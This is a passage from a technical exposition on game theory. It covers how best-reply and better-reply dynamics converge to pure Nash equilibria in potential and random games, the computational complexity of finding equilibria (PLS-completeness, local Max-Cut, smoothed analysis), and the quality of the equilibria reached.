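If $p$ is one half, four outcomes are equally likely at (C,X). If both players move, play goes to (B,Z), and if neither moves, it stays at (C,X). If only the row player moves, play reaches the equilibrium (B,X), and if only the column player moves, it reaches the equilibrium (C,Z). The chances are the same at (B,Z), so the players have a one-in-two chance of reaching an equilibrium in each round and take two rounds on average. They are equally likely to end with a payoff of 6 or 9.

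The same reasoning works in any finite potential game. At every profile that is not an equilibrium, there is some chance that exactly one player moves and gains by it. The players therefore have a positive chance of following a one-at-a-time path to an equilibrium. By the argument about random play in the last section, they reach an equilibrium with probability one, and after that nobody has a reason to move. They don't need to agree on an order of play, or even know that the others are pausing.

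The argument needs only one path to an equilibrium from each profile, so it also covers games with cycles. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2023) credits Peyton Young with the result that best replies with inertia reach a pure equilibrium in every game where some best-reply path leads to one from each profile. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024) describes a version for better replies that reaches an equilibrium in every weakly acyclic game. In this version, a player who could gain by switching chooses at random among its better replies and its present strategy, so it sometimes keeps its present strategy.

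Inertia only slows the cycle in the version of Matching Pennies where a player who chooses E alone gets −2. Only the loser wants to move at a coin profile, so the players already move one at a time even without inertia.

Players with inertia can also use a longer memory. *Joint strategy fictitious play with inertia for potential games* (Marden, Arslan and Shamma, 2009) studies a process in which each player chooses the strategy that would have done best against the combinations of choices the others actually made in the past. With inertia, this process reaches a pure equilibrium in every finite game with a generalized ordinal potential.

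Moves can interfere with each other even when they aren't exactly simultaneous. In *Distributed best response dynamics with high playing rates in potential games*, each player starts to revise at random times and needs a moment to work out its best reply. If another player switches during that moment, the reply is out of date and can lower the potential. Play still reaches an equilibrium eventually.

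### How often should players move?

In the three-by-three example, exactly one player moves with probability $2p(1-p)$. Escaping the cycle takes two rounds on average if $p$ is 0.5. It takes about fifty if $p$ is 0.99, because the players nearly always move together, or if $p$ is 0.01, because they nearly always both wait.

Penna and Viennot (2016), in *Independent Lazy Better-Response Dynamics on Network Games*, study this trade-off on networks. In their simplest game, each player chooses black or white and receives 1 for every neighbour with the same colour. Whenever one player improves alone, the number of mismatched links (those between players of different colours) falls. Each player revises independently with probability $p$, so two given neighbours both revise with probability $p^2$. When $p$ is small, the gains from single moves therefore outweigh the interference between neighbours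 on average. If nobody has more than $\Delta$ neighbours and $p = 1/(2\Delta)$, the expected time to reach an equilibrium is at most proportional to $\Delta$ times the initial number of mismatched links.

Players who move too often for the number of neighbours they have can take far longer to reach equilibrium. In one example, there are two groups of 300, and every player is linked to everyone in the other group and to nobody in their own. The first group has 200 whites, the second has 200 blacks, and each player revises with probability one half. The whites in the first group face a mostly black second group, so about 100 of them turn black, while about 100 blacks in the second group turn white for the same reason. The first group now has about 200 blacks and the second about 200 whites, which is the starting position with the colours exchanged. This swap repeats until an unlikely set of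 revisions breaks the pattern. Penna and Viennot prove that for any fixed revision probability $p$, some starting positions in such a network have an expected time to equilibrium that grows exponentially with the number of players.

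## How often do paths converge in a game drawn at random?

Most of the guarantees so far depend on some structure in the payoffs. To find out what happens without such structure, theorists draw the payoffs at random and calculate the probability that play reaches an equilibrium. They usually draw each player's payoff at each profile independently from a continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. Players move one at a time.

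The choice of payoff distribution doesn't matter, because best replies depend only on how players rank their payoffs. If a player has $m$ strategies, each is the best reply to a given combination of the others' strategies with probability $1/m$. Every pattern of best replies is therefore equally likely, so the probability that a random game has some property equals the fraction of all patterns that have it. Heinrich and colleagues use "all games" in this sense.

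The average number of pure equilibria is exactly one, whatever the size of the game. With two players and $n$ strategies each, for example, there are $n^2$ profiles, and in each one both players are playing best replies with probability $1/n^2$. In large games the number of equilibria approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean one, so about 37% of games have no pure equilibrium, and no process can reach one in more than about 63% of games.

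The share of all possible games in which paths converge does not measure how often they converge in the games people actually face. Drivers' delays and Cournot's profits follow from a common rule, and independent draws almost never produce that kind of regularity. With two players and two strategies each, 14 of the 16 possible patterns of arrows contain no cycle. With three players, 1,862 of 4,096 do not, or 45%. Johnston and colleagues prove that with $n$ players, cycle-free games make up at most $e^{-cn2^n}$ of the games that have a pure equilibrium, for some constant $c>0$. So potential games, which include most of the examples in the earlier sections, are very rare among random games with many players. Random games show what to expect if we know nothing about the payoffs, and how that depends on the number of players and the order of play.

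### Two players with independent payoffs

Karelas and colleagues count cycles using the graph with one arrow from each strategy to the best reply against it. When payoffs are independent, each arrow points to a random strategy of the other player. A loop through $\ell$ of each player's strategies has $2\ell$ arrows, each of which is present with probability $1/n$. Multiplying by the number of possible loops gives the average number of loops of this length:

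$$\frac{1}{\ell}\left(\frac{n!}{(n-\ell)!\;n^{\ell}}\right)^2.$$

If $\ell$ is small compared with $\sqrt n$, this is about $1/\ell$. A large game therefore has on average one equilibrium ($\ell=1$), half a cycle of four profiles, a third of a cycle of six, and so on. Cycles much longer than $\sqrt n$ are rare, because a chain that long has usually returned to a strategy it has already used. The longest cycle is therefore of order $\sqrt n$, and summing $1/\ell$ up to that length gives about $\tfrac12\log n$ cycles in total, counting equilibria and using natural logarithms. When each player has ten strategies, the exact average is 1.66, with one equilibrium and 0.66 true cycles.

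Equilibria are harder to reach than these averages suggest. Heinrich and colleagues show that play is about equally likely to end in a short cycle of any given length. For example, cycles of six profiles are a third as common as equilibria, but three times as many paths lead to each one. Because play can end in cycles of many different lengths, the chance of reaching an equilibrium from a random start is about $\sqrt{\pi/m}$ when both players have $m$ strategies and $m$ is large. The table uses Heinrich and colleagues' exact formula.

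| Strategies per player | Games with a pure equilibrium | Chance that best replies reach one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 67% | 48% |
| 100 | 64% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.5% |

The square root comes from the same reasoning as the birthday problem. A path typically makes on the order of $\sqrt m$ moves before a player returns to an earlier strategy, after which the moves repeat. Each new profile has a $1/m$ chance of being an equilibrium, so the chance that the path reaches one is of order $1/\sqrt m$.

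Drawing the next mover at random doesn't help two players, because after the first best reply their moves alternate anyway.

### Two players with a shared payoff

To study common-interest games, Karelas and colleagues draw one number for each profile and give it to both players. A profile is then an equilibrium if its payoff is the largest in its row and its column. Together these contain $2n-1$ cells, since the profile itself belongs to both, and each cell is equally likely to hold the largest payoff. The average number of equilibria is therefore

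$$n^2\times\frac{1}{2n-1}=\frac{n^2}{2n-1}.$$

With ten strategies per player, a random two-player common-interest game has an average of 100/19, or about 5.3, pure Nash equilibria, compared with one when payoffs are independent. In both cases, a cell has a one-in-ten chance of being the row player's best reply. If it is, the chance that it is also the column player's best reply is still one in ten when payoffs are independent. When the payoff is shared, that chance is 10/19, because the highest of the ten payoffs in a column is probably high compared with the others in its row too.

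In large games the average is about $n/2$, and the number is rarely far from it. When each player has 100 strategies, the average is about 50 and the standard deviation is about 3.5.

There are no true cycles, and best-reply paths are short. For small $k$, the average number of chains of $k$ best replies is about $2n/k!$. A chain can start from any of the $2n$ strategies, but it continues only if each new row or column contains a payoff higher than any in the rows and columns already visited. The chance of this is about 1/2 at the second move, 1/3 at the third, and so on. When each player has a million strategies, there are on average about 5.5 chains of nine moves and 0.55 of ten. Karelas and colleagues prove that the longest path grows like $\log n/\log\log n$.

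They compare these games with symmetric games, in which swapping the players' strategies swaps their payoffs, and zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

| Random game | Average number of pure equilibria | With $n=10$ | Average number of cycles in a large game, counting equilibria | Length of longest cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent payoffs | $1$ | 1 | $\tfrac12\log n$ | order $\sqrt n$ |
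| Symmetric | $2-1/n$ | 1.9 | $\tfrac34\log n$ | order $\sqrt n$ |
| Zero-sum | $(n!)^2/(2n-1)!$ | 0.0001 | $\tfrac12\log n$ | order $\sqrt n$ |
| Common-interest | $n^2/(2n-1)$ | 5.3 | $n/2$ | 2 (equilibria only) |

When players' interests are opposed, pure equilibria nearly disappear, but the number of true cycles hardly changes. A later section covers partly correlated payoffs, which fall between these cases.

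### Fixed rotation and random order

With three or more players, the order of play matters a great deal. Heinrich and colleagues prove that in a large game with independent payoffs, players who take turns in a fixed rotation almost never reach a pure equilibrium, even though 63% of games have one. Let $q$ be the number of profiles divided by the largest number of strategies that any player has. This is the smallest number of combinations of the others' strategies that any player might face. With $n$ players, the probability of reaching an equilibrium lies between

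$$\frac{1}{4\sqrt{nq}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{6n\sqrt{\log q}}{\sqrt q}.$$

Both bounds approach zero as the number of players grows, or as the number of strategies grows for at least two players. For thirty players with two strategies each, the upper bound is about 3.5%. It is too loose to be useful for small games, where it can exceed 100%, but in simulations even small games with the same $q$ had similar chances of convergence. Games with ten players and two strategies each should therefore reach an equilibrium about as often as games with two players and 512 strategies each, in roughly 8% of cases.

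Play in a fixed rotation can fail to converge because once a player faces the same combination of strategies on two different turns, the moves in between repeat forever. Under random order, a different player may move the next time that combination comes up and lead play out of the cycle, as in the routing game.

*Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues, 2019) studies games in which many players have two strategies each and best-reply in random order. If the game has a pure equilibrium, the probability that the players reach one approaches 1 as the number of players grows. They therefore reach one in about 63% of all such games, which is the share that have a pure equilibrium. Heinrich and colleagues found nearly the same frequency in simulations with more strategies, even in quite small games, as long as there were at least three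 players.

Ties make equilibria much more common. Suppose two independent payoffs are equal with probability $\alpha$. A player with two strategies then has nothing to gain by switching with probability $(1+\alpha)/2$, so a game with $N$ players has on average $(1+\alpha)^N$ equilibria among its $2^N$ profiles. If every payoff is a win or a loss with equal probability, $\alpha$ is one half, and a ten-player game has about 58 equilibria on average. Almost none of them are strict, so this count depends on the convention that indifferent players stay put.

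Amiet and colleagues proved that play in random order almost always reaches an equilibrium in large games if $\alpha$ is positive but below about 0.68. With more ties, there are also many traps, which are sets of profiles that players can enter but not leave and that contain no equilibrium. Collevecchio, Nguyen and Zhong (2024), in *Finding Pure Nash Equilibria in Large Random Games*, extended the result to every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. They proved that traps and equilibria cluster together, but that equilibria are so much more numerous that play nearly always reaches one first. Their theorem also covers players who switch at random without looking at their payoffs and stop only at an equilibrium. Play therefore converges in these games in large part because they have so many equilibria.

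### Why a third player makes such a difference

Johnston and colleagues call a game connected if it has a pure equilibrium and best-reply paths lead from every non-equilibrium profile to every pure equilibrium. This is stronger than weak acyclicity, which requires a path to only one pure equilibrium. In a connected game, players who move in random order reach an equilibrium with probability one, but the starting profile does not determine which one.

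They prove that if there are enough players relative to the number of strategies, at most a fraction $e^{-cn}$ of the games with a pure equilibrium are not connected, for some constant $c>0$. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) fixes the number of players and lets the number of strategies grow. The share of games with a pure equilibrium that are not connected then approaches 100% with two players, about 1.3% with three and about 0.002% with four.

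We can see where these numbers come from by tracing best replies backwards from an equilibrium. Consider the profiles that differ from the equilibrium only in player 1's choice. From any of them, player 1's best reply leads straight back to the equilibrium. But best replies can lead to one of these profiles only if one of the other $n-1$ players is already using a best reply there. When everyone has many strategies, on average about $n-1$ of these profiles meet this condition. The same count applies at each further step back.

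With two players, each step back along a trail from an equilibrium leads to one new profile on average, so the trail eventually dies out and only a small part of the game leads to the equilibrium. With three players the average is two, and most trails keep spreading. The probability $y$ that a trail dies out is the smallest positive solution of $y=e^{(n-1)(y-1)}$. An equilibrium has one trail for each player, so all of them die out with probability $\lambda=y^n$, which is about 0.8% for three players.

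The number of these hard-to-reach equilibria approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$, and the number of other equilibria follows one with mean $1-\lambda$. A large game is connected if it has none of the first kind and at least one of the second. As a share of the games with a pure equilibrium, this comes to

$$\frac{e^{-\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(1-\lambda)}\right)}{1-e^{-1}},$$

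which is the limit that Johnston and colleagues prove for three or more players. With two players, $\lambda$ is 1 and the formula gives zero.

Their 2026 paper also proves that as the number of players grows, the connected share approaches 100% however many strategies each player has.

### When better replies succeed and best replies fail

*When "Better" Is Better Than "Best"* (Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza, 2020) compares two processes in two-player games drawn at random. In one, the player on turn chooses a best reply, and in the other, the player chooses at random among all better replies. As the number of strategies grows, the better-reply process reaches a pure equilibrium with probability approaching 1 if the game has any, while the best-reply process almost always gets stuck in a cycle.

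This is because best-reply cycles form much more easily than traps for better replies. Best replies stay inside a set of four profiles if each move leads to the mover's best available strategy. For every better reply to stay inside, the set's two profiles in each row and column must also give the mover the two highest payoffs in that entire row or column. With ten strategies each, a game has on average 0.4 best-reply cycles of four profiles, but only about one game in 16,200 has a four-profile trap for better replies.

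Larger traps are also unlikely if the game has an equilibrium. A trap cannot include any profile in the equilibrium's row or column, because a player could move from there straight to the equilibrium. At every profile in the trap, each player must therefore get more than they would by switching to their equilibrium strategy. A large trap requires many of these comparisons to hold at once, which is unlikely.

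When each player has only two strategies, a better reply is always a best reply, so this advantage disappears. The table shows how often players reach an equilibrium in games with no ties and at least one equilibrium. "Many" means the limit as the number grows.

| Players and strategies | Best replies, fixed rotation | Best replies, random order | Random better replies, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
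| Two players, two strategies each | always | always | always |
| Two players, many strategies each | almost never | almost never | almost always |
| Three players, many strategies each | almost never | in at least 98.7% of games | in at least 98.7% of games |
| Many players | almost never | almost always | almost always |

The better-reply entries in the last two rows follow from connectedness, because every best-reply path is also a better-reply path.

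### Typical games and worst cases

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in the 2000s that a rule cannot lead players to a pure equilibrium in every game that has one if it stays the same over time and uses only a player's own preferences and the last profile played. Best replies with inertia are such a rule, so they must fail in some games with a pure equilibrium, but they reach one in every connected game. Johnston and colleagues conclude that in games with many players, the games where this rule fails are a vanishing fraction of those that have a pure equilibrium. Their results give no upper limit on how long the players may take to reach one.

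## How many steps does it take to reach equilibrium?

Every improvement path in a finite potential game stops, but it may first pass through an enormous number of profiles. The easiest limit on its length compares the height of the climb with the size of the steps. Let $R$ be the difference between the highest and lowest values of the potential, and suppose that every improving move raises it by at least $\varepsilon$. After $k$ moves the potential has risen by at least $k\varepsilon$, and it cannot rise by more than $R$, so

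$$k\le\frac{R}{\varepsilon}.$$

This bound can be enormous even for a game with a short description, because large payoffs take little space to write down. If payoffs are whole numbers, one more binary digit can double $R$ while the smallest gain stays at 1. Computer scientists therefore compare the number of steps with the length of the game's description. They call a process fast if the number of steps is polynomial, meaning at most some fixed power of that length. An exponential number of steps multiplies each time the description grows by a fixed amount, so the process soon becomes impractical. Two players with random shared payoffs usually stop after a few moves, as the last section showed, so theorists had to construct slow games deliberately.

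### The cut game

The standard construction starts from a network with weighted edges. Each node is a player who chooses one of two sides, and every player receives the total weight of the edges that cross between the sides. Computer scientists call the problem of finding an equilibrium of this game local Max-Cut. Since each player has only two strategies, every better reply is also a best reply.

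Suppose players a, b and c form a triangle in which edge ab has weight 3, bc has weight 2 and ac has weight 1. The two sides are interchangeable, so there are four cases.

| Division | Crossing edges | Payoff | Players who can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| all together | none | 0 | a (to 4), b (to 5), c (to 3) |
| c alone | ac, bc | 3 | a (to 5), b (to 4) |
| a alone | ab, ac | 4 | c (to 5) |
| b alone | ab, bc | 5 | none |

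If all three start together and a moves first, the payoff rises from 0 to 4. Player c then joins a, giving up the edge ac for the heavier edge bc, and play stops at a payoff of 5. If c moves first, b can follow it and c can then move back, so the payoff rises from 0 to 3, then 4, then 5. This path of three moves is the longest, although the bound $R/\varepsilon$ allows five.

Player c moves twice on that path because b's move changes which side is better for c. On any path with more moves than players, some player must move more than once.

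In larger networks the bound can be huge. A network of 100 players has up to 4,950 edges, so if each weight is a whole number with up to twenty digits, about 100,000 digits are enough to write down the game. But the largest possible payoff, and therefore the bound, is about $2.5\times10^{23}$. If all the weights are 1, the bound for the same network is 2,500 moves.

### A path with billions of moves

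Long improvement paths do exist, although a large bound alone doesn't prove it. *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* (Michel and Scott, 2023) constructs a cut game that has only one improvement path from a certain starting profile, and the length of that path is exponential in the number of players.

The network consists of chains of eight players, one chain per level, with a single pair of players at the bottom. The players in a chain start on alternating sides. When the first player switches, the second is then on the same side as the first, so it switches too. This gives the first player of the chain below a reason to switch, which sets off that whole chain and everything beneath it.

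The third player has equally heavy edges to the second and fourth players, and these cancel out after the second player switches. The third player then waits for the chain below to finish, because its choice depends on an edge of weight 1 to that chain's last player. The fourth and sixth players start the chain below in the same way as the second, so each chain runs three times for every run of the chain above it. With $k$ chains, the game has $8k+4$ players and the path has $6\cdot3^k-4$ moves.

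| Chains | Players | Edges | Moves to equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 16 | 14 |
| 5 | 44 | 68 | 1,454 |
| 10 | 84 | 133 | 354,290 |
| 20 | 164 | 263 | 20,920,706,402 |

At one move per second, the 164 players would need more than 600 years. Changing the order of play would not help, because at every profile on the path only one player can gain. The weights have to grow by a factor of eight from each chain to the next, and the largest in the last row is $2^{64}$. (A few weights are negative, so that everyone loses if those edges cross.)

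No player in this network has more than four neighbours. If no player has more than three, every path has at most on the order of $n^2$ moves for $n$ players, whatever the weights. *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP* (2026) recounts the proof, which is due to Svatopluk Poljak. Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons proved a limit of the same order for networks without loops, where players may have any number of neighbours.

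### Is there a faster way to find an equilibrium?

An algorithm might find an equilibrium directly, without following the players' moves. The theory of PLS (polynomial local search) concerns whether this is possible. PLS is the class of problems that ask for a solution no small change improves, where each single improvement is easy to find. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) defines the class using two programs. One computes a solution's successor, which is the next solution to try, and the other computes a solution's score. The task is to find a solution whose successor scores no higher.

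Finding a pure equilibrium of a potential game fits this description, with the potential as the score. So does finding a delivery route that nobody can shorten by exchanging two links. A problem in PLS is PLS-complete if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class.

Alejandro Schäffer and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1991 that local Max-Cut is PLS-complete. Finding a pure equilibrium is therefore PLS-complete even in common-interest games with two strategies per player. *Settling the complexity of local max-cut (almost) completely* (2010) shows that this remains true when no player has more than five neighbours.

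The result carries over to congestion games, because we can rewrite a cut game with positive weights as a congestion game. Each edge of weight $w$ becomes a left resource and a right resource. A player who chooses left uses the left resource of each of its edges, and likewise for right. A resource has delay 0 when one player uses it and delay $w$ for each player when two use it. A player's total delay is then the total weight of its edges that do not cross the cut, so switching sides lowers its delay by the same amount as it raises the weight of the cut. Alex Fabrikant, Christos Papadimitriou and Kunal Talwar showed in 2004 that finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete.

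These results concern games with a compact description, such as a list of weights. With a complete table of the shared payoffs, we could simply look for the largest entry, but for 100 players with two strategies each, the table would have $2^{100}$ entries. Finding the highest payoff from the weights alone is also hard. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a proof that, for any fixed fraction above about 0.878, it is NP-hard to guarantee a cut with at least that fraction of the largest cut's weight.

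Michel and Scott's network proves that improving moves can take exponentially long, but it doesn't rule out a fast method of another kind. PLS-completeness is evidence against one only if some problems in PLS are hard, which nobody has proved. A proof would also show that P doesn't equal NP, that is, that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. If P equaled NP, every problem in PLS would have a fast method. The Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026) ranks P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics.

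Finding an equilibrium is still difficult when players can randomise. Even finding an approximate mixed equilibrium of a congestion game is CLS-complete. CLS is the class of problems that belong to both PLS and PPAD, and PPAD is the class associated with mixed equilibria in general games.

### Congestion games that settle quickly

Some congestion games have no long improvement paths. Suppose each of $n$ drivers chooses one of $r$ roads. There are at most $nr$ different delays, one for each road and number of users. A driver deciding whether to switch compares only two of these delays, so only their order matters. We can therefore replace the shortest delay with 1, the next with 2 and so on, without changing which moves are improvements.

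Rosenthal's potential is now a sum of $n$ whole numbers, none larger than $nr$. Each improving move lowers the sum by at least 1, so there are at most $n^2r$ moves. For 100 drivers and ten roads, the bound is 100,000 moves, even if the original delays had a thousand digits.

The argument fails if each driver uses several road segments, because adding ranks does not always order routes the same way as adding delays. Suppose the possible delays are 1, 5 and 10, with ranks 1, 2 and 3. A route with delays 1 and 10 takes longer than one with delays 5 and 5, but the ranks add up to 4 for both routes.

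Matroid congestion games are an exception. Heiner Ackermann, Heiko Röglin and Berthold Vöcking showed in 2008 that best replies in these games reach an equilibrium in polynomially many moves, whatever the delay functions are. In such a game, a player can always reach a best reply by exchanging one resource at a time, without increasing their total delay at any step. For example, each player may have to connect all the points of a network using as few links as possible.

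An equilibrium in route choice is also easier to find when all drivers have the same origin and destination and delays never fall as traffic grows. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar showed how to find one without following an improvement path. Their method replaces each road segment with parallel links that carry one driver each. The first link has the segment's delay with one user, the second has its delay with two users, and so on. The routing of all drivers with the least total delay in this new network minimises Rosenthal's sum, and standard network-flow algorithms find it quickly.

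### Stopping before an exact equilibrium

If players ignore gains of $\varepsilon$ or less, the bound $R/\varepsilon$ applies no matter how small the ignored gains are. The process then stops at an ε-equilibrium, a profile from which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching alone. In a common-interest game with payoffs between 0 and 1, players who ignore gains of up to 0.01 make fewer than 100 moves.

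This guarantee may be weak for players who have little at stake. In a large cut game, 1% of the payoff range may exceed the total weight of a player's edges, and that player then never moves, even if none of its edges cross the cut. Researchers who study congestion games therefore often use a relative tolerance, under which a player moves only if it can reduce its cost by more than some fraction $\delta$.

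Steve Chien and Alistair Sinclair proved in 2007 that this tolerance leads to fast convergence if all players have the same strategies and one extra user multiplies a resource's delay by at most $\alpha$. Suppose that among the players who can reduce their cost by more than $\delta$, the one with the largest gain always moves. The number of moves is then at most about

$$\frac{n\alpha}{\delta}\log(nC),$$

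where delays are positive whole numbers and $C$ is the highest cost that any player can have. Large numbers now do little harm, because only their logarithm appears.

The proof compares the mover with the player who currently has the highest cost, which is at least $1/n$ of the potential. Since everyone has the same strategies, that player could copy the mover's new choice and incur at most $\alpha$ times the mover's new cost. If copying would cut the high-cost player's cost by more than a fraction $\delta$, then a large gain is available. Otherwise, the mover's current cost must be fairly high, so its gain is large too. In both cases, the move lowers the potential by at least a fraction $\delta/(n\alpha)$.

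The condition that players have the same strategies is essential. Alexander Skopalik and Berthold Vöcking proved in 2008 that in general congestion games, finding an approximate equilibrium is PLS-complete for any efficiently computable relative tolerance. The problem is no easier in the worst case even if we accept profiles where players could divide their total delay by a thousand. They also constructed games in which every path of sufficiently large improvements from some starting profile is exponentially long, even though adding one user to a resource never increases its delay by more than a constant factor.

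Restricting the delay functions makes approximate equilibria easier to find. In 2011, Ioannis Caragiannis, Skopalik and two co-authors gave a fast algorithm for congestion games in which delays grow linearly with the number of users. It finds a profile where no player can reduce its cost by a factor of much more than 2. For delays that are polynomials of a fixed degree, the factor is larger but still constant. The algorithm chooses a short sequence of best replies in which players with high costs settle first. Players who moved in an arbitrary order might not find such a sequence.

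One can also aim for a low combined delay instead of an equilibrium. Most moves on a very long path must bring tiny gains, because their sum cannot exceed $R$, so most of the improvement may come early. Angelo Fanelli, Michele Flammini and Luca Moscardelli confirmed this for linear delays. If every player gets regular turns, on the order of $n\log\log n$ best replies are enough to bring the combined delay within a constant factor of the lowest possible, and some games need that many. Reaching an exact equilibrium may still take exponentially many steps.

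### Slightly perturbed payoffs

The billion-move path depends on exact weights. Two heavy edges must cancel perfectly for an edge of weight 1 to determine a player's move, and even a tiny relative error in the heavy weights would outweigh that edge. This sensitivity may explain why simple local search usually finishes quickly in practice. Computer scientists study this using smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced to explain the speed of the simplex algorithm for linear programming. An adversary chooses the game, the payoffs are perturbed slightly at random, and researchers analyze how long the process takes on the perturbed game.

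In the cut game, each weight is an independent random number between −1 and 1 whose probability density never exceeds $\phi$. For example, if the noise spreads a weight evenly over an interval of width 0.001, $\phi$ is 1,000. A larger $\phi$ lets the adversary control the weights more precisely.

Suppose that no player has more than $\log_2 n$ neighbours. A player's gain from switching is the sum of its edges' weights, each with a plus or minus sign that depends on where the neighbours are. There are at most $n$ combinations of signs for each player and so at most $n^2$ for all the players together. For any one combination, the probability that the gain lies between 0 and $\varepsilon$ is at most $\phi\varepsilon$. If we set $\varepsilon=1/(\phi n^3)$, the probability that any player could ever make a gain this small is at most $1/n$. The total weight of the cut varies by less than $n^2$,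 so with probability at least $1-1/n$ every path has at most

$$\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\le\phi n^5$$

moves, whatever the starting profile and order of play.

This reasoning fails when players have many neighbours, because the number of sign combinations becomes exponential. Schwartzman (2023), in *Local Max-Cut on Sparse Graphs*, instead looks at two consecutive moves by the same player. Adding the two gains cancels the edges to neighbours who moved an even number of times in between, which can leave far fewer combinations. Schwartzman uses this to prove a polynomial bound for networks that are sparse everywhere, even if some players have many neighbours. These include all networks that can be drawn on paper without edges crossing.

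At the other extreme are complete networks, in which every pair of players has an edge with a perturbed weight. *Improving the smoothed complexity of FLIP for max cut problems* (2018) proves a bound on the order of $\phi n^{7.83}$ for these. For arbitrary networks, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP*, proved a bound of

$$\phi\,n^{O(\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

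The exponent grows with the number of players, so the bound is not polynomial, but it is far below exponential. No better bound for arbitrary networks appears to have been published since. Schwartzman calls proving a polynomial bound a major open problem.

Smoothing may not prevent long sequences of moves if several players can move together. Michel and Scott allow up to three nodes to switch at once whenever this raises the total weight of the cut. They construct networks that, even with uniformly random weights and a random starting profile, very likely have a sequence of such moves whose length is exponential in $\sqrt n$. Adding and subtracting many random weights can produce almost any value, so they can build moves with tiny gains. However, their sequences include moves by three nodes where moving only one of them would have raised the weight more. Players who always chose the largest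 improvement would not follow these sequences and might still finish quickly.

### What small mistakes do to the length of a path

Perturbing players' actions, rather than their payoffs, can shorten or lengthen a path. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both receive 1 if they both choose A and 0 otherwise. Both choosing B is an equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching alone. But if each player might choose A by mistake, however rarely, the other does better by choosing A on purpose. Reinhard Selten's perfect equilibrium excludes profiles like (B,B) because it requires an equilibrium to be the limit of equilibria in which players make mistakes with ever smaller probability.

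Anagnostides and colleagues study best replies by players who take into account mistakes so rare that they only break ties between otherwise equally good strategies. Finding a pure perfect equilibrium of a potential game is PLS-complete, just like finding an ordinary pure equilibrium, but the best-reply paths to the two can have very different lengths.

To show that mistakes can shorten a path, they add two players to a slow cut game, each of whom chooses d or e. If both choose e, everyone receives a large reward, plus a bonus for each player on the left. Otherwise the cut game's payoffs apply. If both start at d, neither gains by switching alone, so the other players must follow the exponentially long path. But once each of the two added players allows for the chance that the other will choose e by mistake, both switch to e. Everyone else then moves to the left, and play soon stops.

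The opposite example replaces each node of the cut game with a group of three players, who choose the group's side by majority vote. Everyone's payoff falls slightly when two or more groups are divided, so ordinary best replies soon make nearly all the groups unanimous. No single player can change a unanimous group's decision, so play then stops even if the groups are on the wrong sides. Players who allow for mistakes consider the case where one of their two partners votes the other way. Their own vote would then be decisive, so they vote for the better side. Play therefore continues along the original cut game's path, which can be exponentially long.

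### Avoiding only the worst reply

*Avoiding the Worst* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) weakens the best-reply requirement, asking only that no player use a strategy that is strictly worse than all of its alternatives. With two strategies per player, this is the same as requiring best replies, but with ten it rules out at most one of a player's strategies for any given choices by the others. Finding such a profile in a potential game is still PLS-complete for any fixed number of strategies per player from two upwards.

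The proof starts with a potential game that has two strategies per player and replaces each player with a group. The members' strategies jointly determine which of the two original strategies the group uses, and every member receives the original player's payoff. The rule for combining strategies is chosen so that, at every profile, some member would change the group's decision by switching, whichever other strategy it picked. If the original player could gain by switching, then every alternative is better for this member, so it is using its worst reply. Therefore, if nobody in the new game is using a worst reply, the groups' decisions form an equilibrium of the original game. With three strategies per member, groups of 144 are large enough for such a rule to exist.

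The problem becomes easier if only some players must meet the requirement. When each player has ten strategies, a fast randomised algorithm can find a profile in which 90% of players avoid their worst reply, whether or not the game has a potential. This is plausible because a player who chooses at random avoids the worst reply at least 90% of the time. The same reasoning gives a profile in which 10% of players play a best reply, but finding one in which any larger fixed share do so is NP-hard.

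Long paths can also arise in games designed for practical purposes. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that divides a fixed budget among people who decide whether to contribute content. Each contributor is paid in proportion to how much the platform's total value would fall without them. If additional contributions bring diminishing returns and nobody's cost is as large as the budget, the game has an ordinal potential, so every improvement path stops. But some paths are exponentially long, and finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete. The platform may therefore have to operate while contributors are still joining and leaving, so the paper also bounds the platform's losses when contributors follow learning rules that never settle.

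## How good is the equilibrium that a path reaches?

In a common-interest game, the profile with the highest payoff is always an equilibrium, and an improvement path never ends at a lower payoff than it started with. If players start at a random profile, their average final payoff is therefore at least the average over all profiles, which is about 4.1 in the three-by-three example. With best replies, the average final payoff in that example is 8, because six of the nine starting profiles lead to 9 and the other three lead to 6, whichever player moves first.

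These guarantees don't determine how close to the optimum a path will get. At (B,X), for example, the payoff is 6, and a switch by either player alone lowers it. The players can move directly to (C,Z), where the payoff is 9, only if both switch at once.

### The penalty game

The loss can be much larger, even though the players' interests never conflict. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, introduced a common-interest game in which each player chooses 1, 2 or 3 and the penalty $k$ is zero or negative.

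| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10 | 0 | $k$ |
| **2** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **3** | $k$ | 0 | 10 |

Each player's best reply is to match the other's number, so there are three equilibria, with payoffs of 10, 2 and 10. The first player to move copies the other's number, and play stops. From a random start, the players therefore have a one-third probability of ending at the equilibrium with a payoff of 2.

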